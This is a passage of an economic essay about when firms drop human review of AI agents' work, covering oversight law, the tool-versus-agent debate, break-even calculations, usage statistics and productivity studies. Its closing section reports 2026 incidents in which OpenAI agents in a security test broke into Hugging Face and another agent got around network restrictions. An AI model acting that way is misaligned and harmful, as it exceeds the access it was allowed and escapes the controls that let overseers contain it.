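That reasoning relies on something close to an approval rate, which can't show whether anyone was paying attention, because a careful loan officer with an accurate score would also follow it in most cases. But the court was asking what determined the outcome for the applicant, not whether the officer did her job well. It is less clear how the ruling would apply to a bank whose staff examine every file and could overrule the score, but rarely see a reason to. The court also left the referring German court to decide whether German law contained a valid exception.

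Article 22 concerns decisions about people, so it would cover an AI that rejects loan applications but not a coding agent that edits a file. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says that for oversight under Article 22, or under Article 14 of the AI Act, to be real, reviewers need, among other things, training on cases known to be wrong and the freedom to override the system without harming their careers when they have throughput targets. A reviewer whose manager expects her to process twice as many applications may lack that freedom even if her job description grants it.

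## From usage data to economic pressure toward autonomous agents

Usage records show the share of work that people already hand to AI. Forecasts about autonomous agents usually also depend on demand for autonomy and economic pressure toward it. Demand for autonomy is how much unsupervised AI work buyers would take at each price, quality and level of risk. Economic pressure is the cost or competitive advantage that pushes firms to remove human supervision, whether or not anyone likes it.

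A translation agency could have very different levels of unsupervised work, demand for it, and competitive pressure to adopt it. Its translators check every page, so the observed share of unsupervised work is zero. Its clients would take unchecked translations at half the price, so demand is high, but nobody has offered them any. The agency faces no competitive pressure to drop the checks until a rival makes that offer.

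Commentators sometimes overstate even the observed share. Semafor's *Anthropic report shows scale of AI threat to jobs* (2025) reported that three-quarters of companies working with Claude use it for "full task delegation". The 77% figure from Appel and colleagues is a share of API records, not of companies. If one company sent 77 automated requests and 23 others sent one collaborative request each, 77% of the records would show automation, but only one of the 24 companies would be automating.

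### Tools, agents and bounded services

The argument that competition favors autonomy is older than today's agents. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that developers could build "tool AI", which gives people information and leaves all actions to them. Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that this arrangement would be unstable, for two reasons.

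His economic reason is that a system that acts is worth more than one that only advises, because having a human approve and carry out each action is slow and expensive. A trading firm that had a person confirm every order would lose to one that didn't. His technical reason is that learning to act also makes a system better at answering questions. An agent can choose which data to look at, how long to think and which outside software to use. People who use agents would therefore have an advantage even in work that seems to need only a tool.

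Eric Drexler made the main opposing case in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expects AI to develop as a collection of services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. A customer who wants a bridge design doesn't need a system that pursues its own goals in the world. Developers could combine such services to do anything a general agent could do, and people could oversee the important decisions without approving every step. If Drexler is right, a firm doesn't have to give up control of the outcome to stay competitive.

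Recent products fit parts of both arguments. Coding agents choose their own data and tools, much as Gwern expected, but they usually work on a bounded task and then stop. Anthropic says its customer Nuro runs research agents overnight without step-by-step approval and has people review the finished code in the morning.

Gwern's technical reason is about autonomy, or how much the AI decides while it works, and doesn't give firms a reason to skip checking the result. His economic reason does apply to supervision, but its strength depends on how much a check costs and what it prevents.

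### When dropping review pays

Suppose a firm pays $2 in computing costs for an agent to do a task and $10 for an employee to review the result. With review, 2% of results are wrong. Without it, 10% are wrong. Dropping review cuts the cost of a task from $12 to $2 but adds eight errors per 100 tasks. If an error costs the firm E dollars, dropping review pays when

2 + 0.10E < 12 + 0.02E,

which is when E is less than $125. This is the delegation rule for a firm that places no value on control. The next table changes one number at a time.

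| Change | Dropping review pays if an error costs less than |
|---|---|
| None | $125 |
| Review costs $20 | $250 |
| Computing costs $1 | $125 |
| 5% of unreviewed results are wrong | $333 |
| 8% of reviewed results are wrong | $500 |

Cheaper computing does not change the threshold, because the firm pays for computing whether or not it reviews the agent's work. It may lead the firm to use the agent for more tasks, but it gives no reason to stop reviewing them. The threshold rises when reviewing gets more expensive, when the agent makes fewer mistakes, or when reviewers catch fewer of those mistakes.

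An average share doesn't show how many tasks are near the threshold. Suppose two firms each have 100 tasks and leave 40 of them unreviewed because an error there costs only $50. On the other 60 tasks, an error costs $200 at one firm and $5,000 at the other. If the cost of reviewing doubles, the unsupervised share rises from 40% to 100% at the firm with $200 errors and stays at 40% at the other.

Competition can force a firm to drop supervision that its staff prefer. Suppose an error costs $50, and a task costs $13 in all with review and $7 without it. If staff value review at $8 a task and it prevents $4 worth of errors on average, it is worth $12 to a firm that respects its staff's wishes. Review costs $10, so the firm keeps it.

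If a rival then drops review and charges $7, the firm has to match that price, find customers who will pay for checked work, or lose $6 on every task.

Competition doesn't always favor dropping review. If an error costs $500, reviewed work costs $22 in all and unreviewed work $52, so a rival that skips review loses money, provided it pays for its own errors. If its customers bear nine-tenths of the cost of errors, unreviewed work costs the rival only $7, and it can undercut firms that review their work as long as buyers can't tell how often it makes mistakes.

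### Do low shares mean weak pressure?

The argument that a low share means weak pressure has these steps:

1. Firms leave only a small share of their AI work unsupervised.
2. They would already have dropped supervision wherever that paid.
3. Supervision therefore still pays on most tasks.
4. On most of those tasks, it pays by a wide margin.
5. Firms are therefore under little pressure to drop it, now or soon.

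The automation share can't establish the starting level of autonomy, because it doesn't record whether anyone checked the work. The assumption that firms have already adjusted is also doubtful. Appel and colleagues quote a paper on technology adoption which argues that firms usually choose between adopting now and waiting, rather than deciding against adoption for good. They also found that API customers give Claude much longer inputs for tasks with longer outputs, and suggest that firms may have to reorganise their data before they can automate complex work. A firm whose salespeople haven't written down most of their client history may have a low automation share today and a strong reason to raise it.

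Usage records also don't show the margin, as the two firms with a 40% share illustrate. A firm with a low share can face more pressure because it is still paying for reviews of most of its tasks. At $10 per review, a firm that reviews 90 of 100 tasks could save up to $900 by stopping, while one that reviews ten could save at most $100.

### Do rising shares mean strong and lasting pressure?

This argument holds only if firms dropped supervision because it put them at a disadvantage. Appel and colleagues offer other explanations for the rise in directive chats, including better models, users who had learned to delegate, and a change in who was using Claude. Even a firm with no competitors would review an agent's work less if the agent made fewer mistakes.

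The cause of a rise in delegation must also persist. A rise caused by better models may well last, but one caused by a temporary discount may not. In chat, for example, the automation share appeared to rise until August 2025 and then partly fall back by November.

Finally, the tasks that firms still supervise must resemble the ones they have stopped supervising. Firms have good reason to start with tasks where errors do little harm. A company that has stopped checking its meeting summaries may go on checking its payroll for years, so a fast early rise in unsupervised use could level off.

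### Human attention at Anthropic

A better test for pressure is whether supervision is becoming more expensive. In their October 2026 study of Anthropic's staff, Wilmers and colleagues call human attention the bottleneck on agents' output.

Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales* explains how researchers calculated six agent hours for every employee hour. They assumed that employees work 40 hours a week. For agents, they added up the running time of every agent and subagent, leaving out waits of more than 30 minutes. If employees worked 60 hours a week, the ratio would be four to one. Agent hours don't measure output, since five subagents that search the same files for an hour count as five hours.

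Agents spent about 80% of the elapsed time in interactive sessions waiting for new instructions. The Fortune article *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports this correctly in its text, but its summary line misstates the figure as 80% of session delays.

An agent can be waiting for instructions without waiting for approval. Anthropic says auto mode is the default for Claude Code inside the company, so approvals of individual actions probably cause little of the delay. Even if all those approvals were removed, an agent would still need instructions for what to do next.

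Leaving an agent idle also costs the company almost nothing if the next task isn't worth much. Unlike an employee on salary, an agent generates no tokens to pay for while it waits. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

The growth of "meta-work" is more direct evidence that supervising agents takes effort. Meta-work includes writing instructions for agents, building systems to monitor them, coordinating several at once and reviewing their results. According to Diario TI, meta-work rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. One employee described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention", and another described an "eternal pressure" to move fast and use Claude for everything.

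These findings suggest that Anthropic has a growing incentive to save its staff's attention, but so far it seems to have responded partly by putting more work into supervision. The share is measured in sessions, not hours, and doesn't separate reviewing from writing instructions, so it can't show whether each piece of work gets more or less checking. Anthropic also sells the agents its staff use, and the researchers acknowledge that it isn't typical of most companies.

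### More code, but few more releases

If human work is the bottleneck, faster AI should raise final output much less than it raises the amount of AI work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tested this with data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, before the tools had spread so widely.

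| Tools adopted | Cumulative rise in commits (recorded code changes) |
|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 40% |
| Plus agents that work alongside the developer | 140% |
| Plus agents that work on their own | 180% |

With all three kinds of tool, the number of projects rose by 50% and the number of releases by 30%. A September revision with more than 500,000 developers put the increases at 240% for commits, 80% for projects and 30% for releases, according to Diario TI.

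The contrast between 180% and 30% slightly overstates the gap. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, notes that the researchers didn't calculate an effect on releases for autonomous agents, because those agents can't release software directly. For the other tools, the gap is still large, with 140% more commits but only about 30% more releases. Some of it may be a delay, since code may not reach users until long after it is written.

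Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. This means that one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version of their model, with a single stage and equal weights, shows how much this matters. Let A be the amount of AI-written code and H the amount of human effort, both starting at 1. Output is then

(½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

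If A rises to 2.8, an increase of 180%, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited code would raise output by no more than 26%. But if A rises to 2.8 and human effort doubles, output rises by 127%.

Once code is plentiful, a firm gains most by expanding or speeding up the human stages. That puts pressure on reviewers, but it doesn't mean firms should stop reviewing. They could instead hire more reviewers or build better testing tools. Human effort in the model also includes deciding what to build, which people would still have to do if firms skipped review.

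Demand may be a bottleneck too. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in major app marketplaces but no increase in total use. If few people want the extra software, releasing it sooner is worth little. Their data exclude software that companies build for internal use, where unsupervised agents might be more valuable.

Anthropic reports a more favorable result for automated approval. Among Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode, users "ship about 25% more PRs" (pull requests). Anthropic doesn't explain how it made the comparison. These customers chose to adopt auto mode, and people with more code to write have more reason to turn off interruptions, so they might have submitted more pull requests anyway. Releases may also rise less than pull requests. Demirer and colleagues found that agents working alongside developers raised pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. At that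 ratio, 25% more pull requests would mean about 8% more releases.

### How much price matters

Demand for autonomy depends on price, and Appel and colleagues tried to measure how much price affects what API customers do. They compared the average cost of the API records for each occupational task with how often the task appeared. Across broad occupational categories, a 1% higher cost was associated with about 3% more use. This doesn't mean customers prefer to pay more, since some tasks, such as coding, are both expensive and very popular.

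Appel and colleagues then compared individual tasks, adjusting for occupational category and for how people in chat worked with Claude on the same tasks. Tasks that cost 1% more had 0.29% less use, so a task that cost 10% less would be expected to have about 3% more. They call this weak price sensitivity and suggest that capability and the value of automating a task matter more. Cost explained only 2.5% of the variation that remained after the adjustments.

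The estimate compares different tasks at the same prices, so it doesn't show what happens when a price changes. Some tasks cost more than others mainly because they use more tokens, and longer tasks may also be more valuable. Appel and colleagues note that their question differs from whether total use of Claude responds to competitors' prices.

Token prices are also only part of the cost of supervised work. In the break-even example, halving the cost of computing lowers the total from $12 to $11, while halving the cost of review lowers it to $7. Customers could be almost indifferent to token prices and still be very sensitive to the cost of supervision. No published figures show how customers respond to supervision costs.

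Cheaper AI work can also create new work instead of replacing supervised work. In an August 2025 survey by Anthropic, its staff estimated that they would not otherwise have done 27% of the work they did with Claude. Demand for such work could grow quickly without leading anyone to drop an existing check.

### Automation shares as inputs to forecasts

Economists also forecast AI's effects from usage data. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) measures each occupation's risk of displacement by combining what language models could do in theory with how people use Claude, giving more weight to automated uses. If the data count an email as automated when the user rewrote it before sending, the measure will overstate the risk to the user's occupation.

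Small changes in assumptions can greatly alter such forecasts. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*, Anthropic first estimated that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US productivity growth. It lowered this to 1.0 to 1.2 points after adjusting for how often Claude fails, and to 0.6 to 0.8 after allowing for bottlenecks.

In September 2026, Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and three co-authors published *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute. The paper describes three scenarios for the US economy in 2030 (NDTV Profit, 2026). When AI fully automates a task in the model, all the wages for that task go to the owners of capital, so the share of AI work that is fully automated is an important assumption.

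| | Substantial scenario | Extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|
| AI work that is fully automated (assumed) | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labor's share of income, now 60% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 4.5% | 17.9% |

The scenarios differ in other ways, such as how many tasks AI can do, so the automation share doesn't explain the whole difference. The economists stress that the scenarios are not forecasts. The results also can't be evidence that firms will automate 75% or 90% of AI work, because the economists assumed those shares.

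The 75% in the substantial scenario is close to the 77% automation share that Appel and colleagues found in API traffic, but the two measure different things. Many of the API records counted as automated may be drafts that an employee reads and corrects, and that employee still earns wages. If employees read and corrected half of these records, the fully automated share would be about 38%.

### What the 2026 incidents changed

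Accidents can push firms back toward supervision by raising what they expect an error to cost. In the break-even example, a firm that estimates this cost at $100 will drop review. If it raises its estimate to $150 after an accident at another company, review prevents $12 worth of errors for $10, and the firm should bring it back.

AI companies did slow down after agents caused harm in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, after another agent got around network restrictions, the company announced a wider pause for its most capable models. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, later reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October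 release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

These decisions show that a company with strong rivals can still reverse some steps toward autonomy. But they mostly concerned OpenAI's own training, testing and releases. A company whose agents attack another business faces investigations and lasting damage to its reputation, while a customer whose agent formats spreadsheets has much less reason to change its habits.

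No published figures show whether customers delegated less after the incidents. In the same months, Anthropic extended its auto mode default, moving its product settings toward less human approval. Auto mode replaces the human check with an automated one, so a company could see the change as a response to the risks rather than a decision to ignore them. OpenAI's researchers also kept increasing their use of agents, though they may have supervised the agents as closely as before.

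Customers can change a setting back in seconds, but rebuilding a team of reviewers takes longer. In an internal survey in April 2026, about a third of Anthropic's machine-learning managers and a fifth of its software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*. Suppose a firm has let its reviewers go and replacing them would cost $20,000. If bringing back review saves $2 a task, the firm needs 10,000 tasks to recover the cost. With fewer tasks, it would keep running the agent unsupervised, even though it would have kept its reviewers if it had known the true cost of errors from the start.
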